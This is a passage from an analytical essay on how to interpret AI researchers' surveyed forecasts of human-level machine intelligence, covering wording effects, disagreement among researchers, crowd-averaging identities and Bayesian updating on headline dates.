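If the respondents' main weakness is that they were never trained to forecast, people with a proven forecasting record should do better. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks experts and superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on other subjects, the same questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

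These experts take more care than ESPAI respondents can, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey and writing down their reasons. In late 2024, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of problems like those that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems at the time. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, while members of the public expected 50%. The median expert still expected AI in general to advance much more slowly than the heads of the leading AI companies did, though this disagreement doesn't show who is right.

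A proven forecasting record made little difference to the answers. The superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they tended to expect slightly less progress. They will turn out slightly more accurate than the experts only if AI advances more slowly than the experts expect.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions different from the timing of HLMI. The tournament questions they answered were mostly about geopolitics and resolved in more than a month but less than a year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Forecasters could learn from hundreds of results. Kahneman and Klein require this kind of feedback, and forecasts of HLMI can't provide it.

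Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts an event only from how often it has happened before. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 points on those about AI. As Alexander says, the AI questions may just have been harder. But the forecasts about AI were still clearly better than the rule, so AI is not completely unpredictable, at least over the short periods that most Metaculus questions cover.

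### Do researchers know what is missing?

Some defenders of the surveys reply that a researcher who gives a bad date may still know what today's systems lack. She may have no idea how to turn that knowledge into a probability for each year, so her answers may be erratic and change with the wording of the question even though her knowledge stays the same.

On this view, readers should treat the dates as statements about what is missing. An answer of less than five years means the researcher thinks all the main components exist and only engineering remains. An answer of 20 or 90 years means the researcher thinks important pieces are missing and can't see how to get them. This is the best defence of the surveys against their record so far. It also partly explains the gap between the dates for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116), since both could mean "not with what we have now".

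The milestones allow a partial test. Researchers may be bad at converting their knowledge into dates but still consistently give later dates to tasks that need more advances. If so, the order of the tasks should be right even if every date is wrong. But for the 2022 wave, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected order and the order in which AI achieved the tasks, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. AI had still not achieved the task respondents expected first, Angry Birds.

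The test is rough, because few tasks had been achieved and half of them shared the same median date, which leaves little order to compare. Respondents also put poker and simple programming years away after machines had already managed both, which is a more serious problem for the defence. That error can't be explained by respondents being bad at converting knowledge into dates, because they didn't know what machines could already do.

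Perhaps this was because a specialist in computer vision may have had to answer a question about poker. Researchers probably know their own area far better than these results suggest. But a forecast for all tasks also depends on areas outside their own.

The ESPAI does have a question that comes closer to researchers' own knowledge. It asks how much of the distance to human-level performance their area has covered since they started working in it, and the organisers do the conversion into years. If a researcher has worked in an area for *w* years and it has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in that time, a steady pace gives

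remaining years = *w* × (1 − *f*) / *f*

If an area has covered 40% of the distance in a researcher's 12 years there, the rest would take another 18 years at the same rate. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues report a median of 19 years for such extrapolations, which is fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI but far from the 93 for FAOL.

The 19 years refer to a single area, so they don't directly support the HLMI date. HLMI needs all the areas, and if half of them will take more than 19 years, the slowest may take much longer. The calculation also leaves out acceleration, though 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% in the first half. The first problem makes 19 years too short as an estimate for HLMI and the second makes it too long, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

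The defence also works better if what remains is mostly engineering, because someone who knows the missing pieces can estimate how long they will take. If HLMI needs a new idea, even someone with a perfect list of what is missing can't predict when the idea will come. So the researchers' knowledge is most useful for forecasting if HLMI is already near, and least useful if it is as far away as the surveys usually report.

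### From five years to twenty-four

Researchers' record on tasks they expected within five years can lower confidence in their forecasts of a date decades away, because someone who is wrong about what machines can do today bases the longer forecast on that mistake. But the record doesn't show how to correct the date.

The same record of short-range forecasts can support different corrections to the HLMI date. Suppose that tasks which researchers expect in five years typically arrive after one. Their forecasts are then four years too late, and subtracting four years from the 2023 survey's headline date for HLMI moves it from 2047 to 2043. But the forecasts are also too long by a factor of five, and dividing the 24 years between 2023 and 2047 by five moves the date to about 2028.

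It might support neither. Most of the tasks that machines achieved sooner than the 2022 respondents expected involved language or code, and ChatGPT alone achieved several of them at once. Folding laundry took longer than the 2016 respondents expected. HLMI will arrive only when machines can do the last and hardest task, so if that task is physical, researchers could keep underestimating progress in language and still predict HLMI too early.

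## What does disagreement among researchers show?

The 2047 date is an average over people who strongly disagree. In AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 answers, a quarter of respondents put the chance that all human work would be automated by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of estimates ranged from 25% to 100%.

Those ranges combine answers about HLMI and FAOL, given both as years and as probabilities, so some of their width comes from the wording effects described earlier. But people who answered the same question still disagreed. The table shows some of the 2023 medians given earlier, with the 15th and 85th percentile answers for each.

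| What the organisers asked for | Lowest 15% at or below | Middle answer | Highest 15% at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

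Researchers disagree about ordinary jobs too. When the organisers asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%.

AI Impacts found that one large group of respondents put the chance of full automation of labor by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, while another put it near 100%. The average for those years is a moderate probability that relatively few respondents gave. Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence are spread more evenly, with no such split.

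Readers can easily miss the disagreement because the published graphs show a narrow band around the average. The band is a confidence interval, which indicates how much the average might change if the organisers drew another sample of the same size. It shrinks as more people answer, even if they agree no more than before. Grace and colleagues warn that it narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, not because the predictions converged. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

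Respondents may not realise how much they disagree. The organisers asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot". Yet about 30% of the people who gave years for HLMI gave answers at or beyond the outer figures in the first row of the table, so they differed from the middle answer by a factor of at least two and a half.

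Some of the disagreement may be about the present rather than the future. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those polled, 3.9% said AGI is impossible and 22.3% said it already exists, slightly more than the 19.4% who thought current methods were enough to build it. The poll is small, so the percentages are rough, but people who disagree about whether AGI exists today must differ over what the words mean or what current systems can do.

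### One person's doubt and the distance between people

A survey that reports only the average forecast doesn't show whether researchers are each unsure or disagree with one another. If everyone at a conference gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, they are all unsure but agree completely. The average would also be 50% if half of them said 0% and the other half said 100%, but then each would be certain and think half their colleagues were wrong.

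If pᵢ is one person's probability and p is the average, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p)²

The first term on the right comes from people's own uncertainty, and the second from the differences between people. For Vienna this gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and for Vancouver 0.25 = 0 + 0.25.

Murphy and colleagues made a similar calculation for their expert panel, which forecast things like AI's share of electricity use rather than HLMI. They found that 49% of the variation came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. The ESPAI answers look similarly mixed. The median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance of HLMI were 45 years apart, which gives an idea of a typical respondent's own uncertainty. The middle 70% of respondents placed a 50% chance of HLMI between 7 and 50 years away, a range of 43 years.

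The distinction matters to anyone who asks a single expert. A journalist in Vienna could call anybody and hear the same thing, but among real AI researchers the answer depends heavily on which one the journalist calls. Murphy and colleagues asked, for instance, how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by 2040. The median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

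### What averaging can repair

An average can be much better than the forecasts that go into it. How much better follows from an identity that the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem in *The Difference* (2007). If people forecast x₁, x₂ and so on, with average x̄, and the true value is T, then

(x̄ − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the crowd's average equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is their average squared distance from the crowd's average. This algebraic identity holds for any set of numbers. Each person's error, xᵢ − T, is the sum of (xᵢ − x̄) and (x̄ − T). Squaring that sum and averaging over everyone gives the identity, because the cross terms cancel.

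Suppose five people forecast that an event is 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 years away, and it happens after 15. Their average is 35 years. The individual errors are 10, 5, 5, 25 and 85 years, and the average of their squares is 1,600. The forecasts lie 30, 25, 15, 5 and 65 years from their own average, which makes the diversity 1,200. So

400 = 1,600 − 1,200

and the crowd is off by 20 years, the square root of 400.

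The crowd's squared error is only a quarter of the average individual's, but three of the five people came closer than the crowd. The person who said 100 years pulls the crowd's forecast far too late, and also raises the average individual error so much that the crowd still looks good in comparison.

Now suppose the event happens after 35 years instead. The five forecasts still have a diversity of 1,200, but the crowd is exactly right, so the average individual squared error is also 1,200. The crowd's average can therefore be perfect or poor when the spread is wide. But a wide spread does guarantee that the individual forecasts are far off on average, because the crowd's squared error can't be negative and so the average individual squared error can never be smaller than the diversity.

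Grace and colleagues take the wide range of answers in their own survey as a sign that respondents are not accurate forecasters, because it "limits the number of them who can be close to the truth". They add that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other contexts, which leaves open how informative the combined forecasts are.

The organisers average probabilities rather than years. An average of years is distorted by a few enormous answers, and for the year when HLMI has a 50% chance of having arrived, it comes to 1,310 years. The identity also holds for probabilities if T is 1 when the event has happened and 0 when it hasn't. In the made-up case from the first section, A, B and C gave HLMI chances of 75%, 50% and 7% within 20 years, and the average was 44%. If HLMI has arrived by then, their average squared error is 0.39, their diversity is 0.08 and the crowd's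 squared error is 0.31. The crowd's error is a little smaller than the average error but much larger than A's, which is 0.06.

### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't remove an error that everybody makes. If all five people above had read the same discouraging article and added 25 years to their forecasts, the average would be 60 years instead of 35. If the event happened after 15 years, the crowd would be off by 45 years instead of 20. The diversity would still be 1,200, because every forecast moved by the same amount, so nobody could detect the extra error from the spread.

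Statisticians describe the general case with a correlation. If *n* people make errors with the same variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the crowd's error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, leaving only the first. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,714 people behind the 2023 HLMI forecast would reduce the error about as much as ten independent people, and surveying another thousand would make almost no difference.

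Nobody knows the real correlation for HLMI, since measuring it would require knowing when HLMI arrives, but there are good reasons to think it isn't zero. AI researchers read the same papers, follow the same news and depend on the same sources of funding and prestige. They also chose the field, and a commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results points out that being an AI researcher "selects for thinking AI is promising". The earlier waves offer more direct evidence. The fixed-years form moves whole groups towards later dates, and ChatGPT's release showed that the median forecasts for several tasks had been too late.

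Close agreement among researchers is also less reassuring than it looks, because they can all share the same error. If all the respondents had said 2047, they might have been repeating one another. The spread in their answers shows that they weren't all copying the same source.

### Laboratories and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, looked at where some of the disagreement comes from. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about whether AI could take over AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

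Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path from today's systems to automated AI research, through steady improvements of the kind they were already making. The academics were more divided, and several thought major obstacles remained. One professor expected AI to improve itself by searching through the many choices in building a model, and saw nothing to stop it from doing a PhD student's work. A PhD student in the same sample doubted that current language models could have groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking.

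That last point seems central to the dispute. Fifteen of the 25, optimists and sceptics alike, distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder. People have good reason to expect a long delay if they think taste in research is rare even among experienced scientists and hard to learn from examples, but little reason if they think models will pick it up like any other skill.

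The interviewees had several explanations for the divide. Company researchers described watching progress from the inside and seeing past objections repeatedly fail. They also said their leaders encouraged talk of AI improving itself. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that people who raise such scenarios risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Some participants said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics added that companies need to impress investors.

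If company researchers became convinced by seeing unpublished results, they know something that academics don't, and their views deserve extra weight. If they joined because they were already convinced, their agreement with one another adds much less evidence. Interviewing researchers once can't show which explanation is right, but interviewing the same people before and after they change employers might.

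The evidence for the divide is also fairly thin. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part, ten of them found through personal contacts and recommendations. One author developed the themes alone, and an AI model sorted the participants into the categories used in the charts. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. But Murphy and colleagues asked about measurable outcomes, and Field and colleagues asked how clear the path looked, so both results could be right. If the divide does extend to dates for HLMI, the ESPAI's dates are probably later than they would be if its sample included more researchers from frontier companies.

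### Whom should a non-expert believe?

In the latest ESPAI wave, a quarter of respondents put the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. In September 2026 the commentator Richard Hanania asked what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers. He thinks people can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that here "the field can't agree on anything". The same complaint applies to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. A reader who wants to defer to AI researchers has to choose which ones, and choosing seems to require expertise that the reader lacks.

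In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that a novice facing experts who disagree can look at how well each side argues and answers objections, how many other experts agree with it, each side's qualifications, what interests might bias it, and how its past claims turned out.

These tests don't show whose forecasts of HLMI to trust. Qualifications don't help much, because Grace and colleagues found that neither citation counts nor years in the field had a significant effect on respondents' forecasts. Those who had studied in Asia again gave earlier dates for HLMI, by 11 years, but that is no reason to trust them more or less. Company researchers and academics both have interests at stake, since companies need investors and academics need approval from sceptical colleagues. Both also appeal to past results, company researchers to those of the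 last few years and academics to those of the last few decades. Goldman puts the most hope in track records, but the ESPAI's respondents don't have one for events decades away.

Goldman points out that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. This is the case ρ = 1 in the formula above. AI researchers don't defer to one another so completely, but participants told Field and colleagues that their own colleagues mostly think as they do, so ten researchers at one company shouldn't count as ten separate opinions.

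Philosophers have also debated how experts should respond when equally capable people disagree with them. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who are equally good at arithmetic and split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less sure of their answer. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Thomas Kelly argues instead that a person who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their view even if an equally able colleague has misjudged it. Kelly's position could justify a researcher's confidence if they happen to be right about HLMI, but it can't help outsiders, who don't know which researcher is right.

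Hanania is right that the field offers no single date to defer to. But a non-expert can defer to the field as a whole by giving each view some weight. This produces a wide range of dates, which is a reason not to be confident in any one of them. Anyone who is sure that HLMI will arrive by 2030, or that it won't arrive this century, must believe that a large share of researchers are badly wrong. That may be true, but claiming it requires an argument, and most non-experts don't have one.

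Disagreement accounted for half of the variation even in the more careful forecasts that Murphy and colleagues collected. This is evidence against the objection that quick answers from people who have barely considered the question exaggerate how much informed experts would disagree. A more serious worry is that researchers may share the same errors, so the truth could lie outside the range of most answers. That would be a reason for even less confidence in any particular date.

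Researchers do agree on some things. In 2023, when the organisers asked for the chance of HLMI within a fixed number of years, at least 85% of respondents gave it no more than a 50% chance within ten years, and at least 85% gave it a 10% chance or more within 40. This agreement is modest and depends on the wording. When the organisers asked instead how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, at least 15% answered seven or fewer.

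The remaining disagreement matters more for some decisions than for others. One commenter on Hanania's post argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy. Similarly, a government that can cheaply monitor AI capabilities has reason to start whether HLMI is seven years away or 50. But a student deciding whether to begin a decade of surgical training would want a much narrower range than AI researchers can give her.

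## How far should a headline date move a reader's own estimate?

Most people who read that AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2042 already have their own estimate. How far they should move it towards 2042 depends on how much more likely researchers would be to give that date if it were right than if it were wrong.

Take a reader who can't decide whether HLMI is nine years away or 36, and who then hears that researchers say 18. If researchers' dates are as likely to be twice as far away as the truth as to be half as far, they would say 18 equally often in both cases, so their answer doesn't help the reader choose. It does count against HLMI arriving next year, because researchers would rarely be wrong by that much. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

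new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of the report if A is true) / (chance of the report if B is true)

To use it, the reader needs some idea of how large researchers' errors are.

### What a larger sample can fix

Part of the error comes from sampling, because another random set of researchers would have given a slightly different date. In 2023, roughly 850 people gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, and the median was 20. Judging from the spread of their answers, the sampling error in the median is about 4%, or less than a year. Four times as many respondents would halve that error.

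Errors that respondents share don't shrink as more people are surveyed. Even if the organisers asked every AI researcher, one form of the HLMI question would probably still give a date about twice as far away as the other.

The choice of whom to invite can also bias the date, and inviting more people of the same kind won't correct it. The December 2024 wave probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff at one such company, Anthropic, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The comparison is with the public rather than with other researchers, so it can't show how far off the survey's date is.

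But such a gap in the sample may have only a modest effect. If researchers at frontier companies make up a tenth of the field, none of them took part, and they give HLMI a 90% chance by 2042, adding them would raise the combined chance for that year from 50% to 54%. On a curve shaped like the 2023 one, this would move the headline date only two or three years earlier.

AI Impacts found a smaller bias of the same kind in 2023. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier, but were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. Even if they made up 40% of the invitation list, correcting for their lower response rate would move the date by less than a year. Question wording affects the date far more than either bias.

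A reader who mistakenly treated the 4% sampling error as the only error would have to replace their own estimate almost entirely with the survey's. They would adopt 18 years if they heard the latest HLMI date, and would adopt 74 years with the same confidence if they heard only the FAOL date.

### A worked example

The conflict between the two dates gives a rough idea of how large the total error might be. The illustrative calculation below uses debatable assumptions.

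Portfolio reports headline dates from the December 2024 wave of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, then 18 and 74 years away. A reader can treat them as two noisy readings of one quantity, the number of years until machines can do all human work. It makes sense to measure the errors on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts the same whether a forecast of two years should have been four or a forecast of 40 should have been 80.

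On this scale the readings differ by ln(74/18), or about 1.41. If each has its own independent error with standard deviation σ, the difference between them has standard deviation σ√2. This gives the estimate

σ = ln(74/18) / √2 ≈ 1.0

An error of 1.0 on this scale is a factor of about 2.7, and about two-thirds of readings should fall within that factor of the truth. If HLMI is 18 years away, researchers are about five times as likely to say "18 years" as they would be if it were three years away, but only 1.3 times as likely as if it were nine years away.

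Now suppose a reader's own median is nine years and the reader is equally uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.0. This means the reader gives about a two-thirds chance to a date between three and 24 years away. Bayes' theorem then says to average the logarithms, weighting each by one over its variance. The variances here are all equal, so the new median is simply the geometric mean:

- after hearing only the HLMI date, √(9 × 18) ≈ 13 years
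- after hearing only the FAOL date, √(9 × 74) ≈ 26 years
- after hearing both, ∛(9 × 18 × 74) ≈ 23 years

A reader who hears one date should therefore move their estimate by four years or by 17, depending on which date it is. The FAOL date is more than eight times as far away as the reader's own, yet it moves their estimate only about a quarter of the way there, measured in years.

The result for both dates changes a good deal with the assumptions:

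| Assumption | Median after hearing both dates |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 23 years |
| The reader is surer of nine years (standard deviation 0.5) | 14 years |
| The reader is less sure of nine years (standard deviation 2) | 31 years |
| Each reading's error is three times as large | 12 years |
| Both readings also share a hidden error with standard deviation 1.0 | 16 years |
| Errors are measured in ordinary years | 34 years |
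| FAOL is a different event, so only the HLMI date counts | 13 years |

The hidden error is the most worrying of these because it moves both dates together, so it can't show up in the gap between 18 and 74. Comparing the four waves doesn't help much either. FAOL came out later than HLMI in all of them, which suggests an error that comes from the question and would recur each time it is asked.

It also matters whether both dates describe the same event. The questionnaire tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, instead describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If that were right, a reader interested in capability should ignore the 74 years, but it conflicts with the questionnaire's instruction, so it isn't a good reason to drop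 the later date.

Dropping it would also remove the evidence that the error is large, making the remaining answer look more trustworthy. The two forms of the HLMI question in 2023 gave 17 and 34 years. If the reader judged the error from those instead, the standard deviation would be only about 0.5, and the HLMI date alone would move the reader from nine years to about 16, further than the 13 in the table.

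In the example, the reader becomes more certain after hearing two dates 56 years apart, which looks wrong. Their two-thirds range ran from three to 24 years before they heard the survey, a factor of more than seven, and runs from 13 to 41 years afterwards, a factor of about three. This happens because the calculation treats σ as known, though two readings are far too few to estimate it well. A sensible reader would move their median less than the example suggests and keep a wider range.

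The reader must also have reached the nine-year estimate without using the surveys. Many people's expectations already reflect headlines about what researchers think, so they would be counting the same evidence twice if they then adjusted their estimates toward a survey's date.

Despite these problems, there is a good argument for giving the survey some weight. In its FAQ, AI Impacts grants that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", but argues that policy decisions rest on guesses about the future anyway, and that many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than one unacknowledged guess. This applies especially to a reader whose own estimate of nine years is also a guess, but it doesn't justify replacing that estimate with the headline date.

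### Can a reader predict the next revision?

The HLMI date moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years and never moved later from one survey to the next. One might conclude that researchers are always behind, and that readers should adopt the date researchers will give in a few years.

The argument has a sound principle behind it. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance today but expects to say 60% next year, the forecaster already has reason to say 60%. For a well-calibrated forecaster who uses all the available evidence, possible revisions must balance. If *q* is the chance of an upward revision, then

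probability now = *q* × (probability after moving up) + (1 − *q*) × (probability after moving down)

A forecaster's expected revision should be zero, but upward and downward revisions don't have to be equally frequent. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance might have an 80% chance of raising that estimate to 55% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 30%, since 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50. This forecaster would usually revise upwards several times in a row without doing anything wrong.

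The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as HLMI by 2060, and only loosely to a headline date, because a date can move even when there is no news. Someone in 2016 might have thought that HLMI had the same chance of arriving each year, if it had not arrived already, and even odds of arriving by 2061. With no news by 2024, they would still have put even odds 45 years away, which moves their date to 2069. The researchers' date moved earlier instead, so they must have seen something that changed their minds.

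The three revisions were one year, 13 years and five years. The second accounts for more than two-thirds of the total and followed what Grace and colleagues call "an eventful year of broad AI progress", which included the launch of ChatGPT. The first is hardly larger than a rounding difference. If each of the two larger revisions had been equally likely to move the date earlier or later, both would have moved it earlier one time in four.

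The 13-year revision also looks smaller as a probability. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. The 2023 forecast reached 50% in 2047 but, in the figures from AI Impacts, didn't reach 80% until 2110. Its probability for 2060 was therefore probably around 60%, about ten percentage points higher than in the 2022 survey.

A ten-point revision is well within what a calibrated forecaster may do. If the forecaster starts at probability *p* and keeps revising until the outcome is known, the squared revisions must add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average, because unpredictable revisions are uncorrelated. Starting from 50%, the expected total is 0.25, and a ten-point revision contributes only 0.01.

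Each wave of the ESPAI surveys people who published in the previous year, so the average forecast can shift because new people have joined the field, even if no one has changed their mind. The expansion to six venues probably didn't cause the drop in 2023, but the people publishing at the original two had also changed since 2016.

Other dates have not moved steadily earlier. The FAOL date moved later before it moved earlier. Grace and colleagues report that of 18 narrower tasks the organisers had asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the following waves and three had earlier ones. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of only one year. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom found a median of 2040 to 2050. They asked different people a different question, so the comparison is loose, but the most recent HLMI date, 2042, falls within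 their range.

The revisions show that researchers in 2016 and 2022 didn't foresee what they would believe by the end of 2024, but not that their forecasts are consistently too late in a way a reader can correct for. Any correction depends on which revisions the reader extrapolates from. If the headline date keeps moving at its average pace since 2016, a survey in about 2030 would give that same year as its headline date. At the pace since 2022, this would happen in about 2027, and at the pace between 2016 and 2022, in about 2040.

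News that the respondents had not seen in December 2024 can still give a reader good reason to expect an earlier date from the next wave. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe how one new estimate changed their forecasts. METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

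Before this, the most bullish forecaster had put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. Such a system could replace all of a company's human researchers, which is a much narrower achievement than HLMI. METR also said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. The forecasters were all reacting to the same estimate, so their agreement doesn't make that estimate more reliable.

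If ESPAI respondents gave earlier dates after such news, that would not show that they had reasoned badly in 2024. The reader should take the news into account directly. Subtracting further years because researchers always seem to move their dates earlier would count the news twice.

### Claims that don't depend on the wording

A reader can avoid much of the trouble with headline dates by relying only on claims that hold for both events and both forms of the question. The table shows whether several such claims hold for the 2023 answers, using the medians and the 15th and 85th percentiles that AI Impacts published. "Years" means the fixed-probabilities form and "chances" means the fixed-years form.

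| Claim | HLMI, years | HLMI, chances | FAOL, years | FAOL, chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 15% of respondents give it a 30% chance or more within 20 years | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| At least 15% give it a 10% chance or less within 20 years | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The median respondent gives it less than a 50% chance within 10 years | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The median respondent gives it at least a 10% chance within 20 years | yes | yes | no | no |
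| The median respondent gives it at least a 50% chance within 40 years | yes | yes | no | no |
| The median respondent gives it less than a 50% chance within 50 years | no | no | yes | yes |

The answers about both HLMI and FAOL support the common claim that a substantial minority of researchers give human-level AI a real chance of arriving within 20 years. At least half of the respondents gave HLMI a 30% chance or more in that time. The support from FAOL is weaker, because the median chance was only 2%. But the 85th percentile was 30%, so about one respondent in seven gave FAOL at least that chance. Among those who answered with a number of years, at least 15% gave FAOL a 50% chance or more within 20 years.

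The claim therefore holds if "a substantial minority" can mean one person in seven and "a real chance" means 30%. Someone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance within 20 years has some reason to raise that figure, whichever wording they prefer. Respondents who were asked for probabilities gave an average of 12% for FAOL and 35% for HLMI over that period.

At least one in seven respondents gave either event a 10% chance or less of happening within 20 years. Someone who is nearly certain that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years can't cite the surveys to show that the field agrees.

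Most of the familiar summaries fail the test. "Researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s" is true only of HLMI, and "researchers think it is about a century away" was true only of FAOL. Even the claims in the first three rows hold only for the ESPAI's demanding definitions. Playtech's reported figures for the small Cybernews poll, which asked only about intellectual work, imply that 66% of researchers thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years.

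Both headline dates in the December 2024 wave fall before 2100, but the FAOL date of 2098 combines the two forms of the question. The fixed-years form gave later dates in each of the first three waves, and on its own it would probably put FAOL after 2100. It is therefore not safe to conclude from this wave that researchers expect machines to be able to do all human work this century.

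## Should the surveys be read as a record of opinion in the field instead?

The headline dates are weak evidence of when HLMI will arrive, but they may still be worth collecting as a record of what AI researchers believe. In a discussion of the ESPAI on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called such surveys "not very useful" for estimating timelines but "very useful" for finding out what machine-learning researchers think about them, "which is important for different reasons".

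The case for reading the surveys as a record of opinion has three premises. The first is that researchers' answers are poor evidence of when human-level AI will arrive, and the wording effects and the mixed record on milestones support it well. The second is that the answers are fair evidence of what researchers think, and the third is that their opinions matter even if they are wrong. The last two premises need more argument.

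### Two defences of asking

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace gives two reasons to ask researchers for guesses that are probably not reliable forecasts. The first is that the survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about it threatening humanity's existence. People have often assumed or claimed that none do, which would be reassuring to the public if it were true.

This defence holds up even though most invited researchers never reply. If a fraction *r* of them answer, a share *s* of those who answer hold some view, and an unknown share *u* of the others hold it, then

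share of everyone invited = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

In 2023, 2,704 people, or 14.6% of those with working addresses, answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues report that 58% of them gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Even if none of the people who didn't answer would have agreed, that is nearly 1,600 researchers, or 8.5% of those with working addresses. The claim that nobody is worried is therefore wrong, as long as a 5% chance of extinction counts as a worry.

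The same formula gives much weaker support to claims about most researchers. If everyone who didn't reply would have agreed, the share would be 94%, so the replies alone can't show whether a majority holds the view. That depends on how similar the researchers who didn't reply are to those who did. AI Impacts has some evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the result. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole group. This doesn't rule out the opposite bias, from people who refuse to take part because they dislike the subject. In 2024 the organisers asked people who declined to take part to explain why. Only about a dozen did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

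Grace's second defence, mentioned earlier, is that policy rests on guesses anyway and should use those of many fairly well-informed people. Using their guesses is an improvement only if researchers guess better than the official who would otherwise decide. The defence therefore works only if the survey answers carry some information about the future, and reading the surveys as a record of opinion was supposed to avoid relying on that.

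If finding researchers calm would be a reason to feel safer, then finding them worried must be a reason to feel less safe. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, thinks a survey is equally likely to find calm or worry, and would lower the estimate to 4% if it found calm. To be consistent, the reader must raise the estimate to 16% if it finds worry, since 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10. If the reader was instead already 90% sure that the survey would find worry, that finding should raise the estimate only to about 10.7%. A survey that finds worry should therefore matter most to people who had believed that the experts were calm.

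### What field opinion is good for

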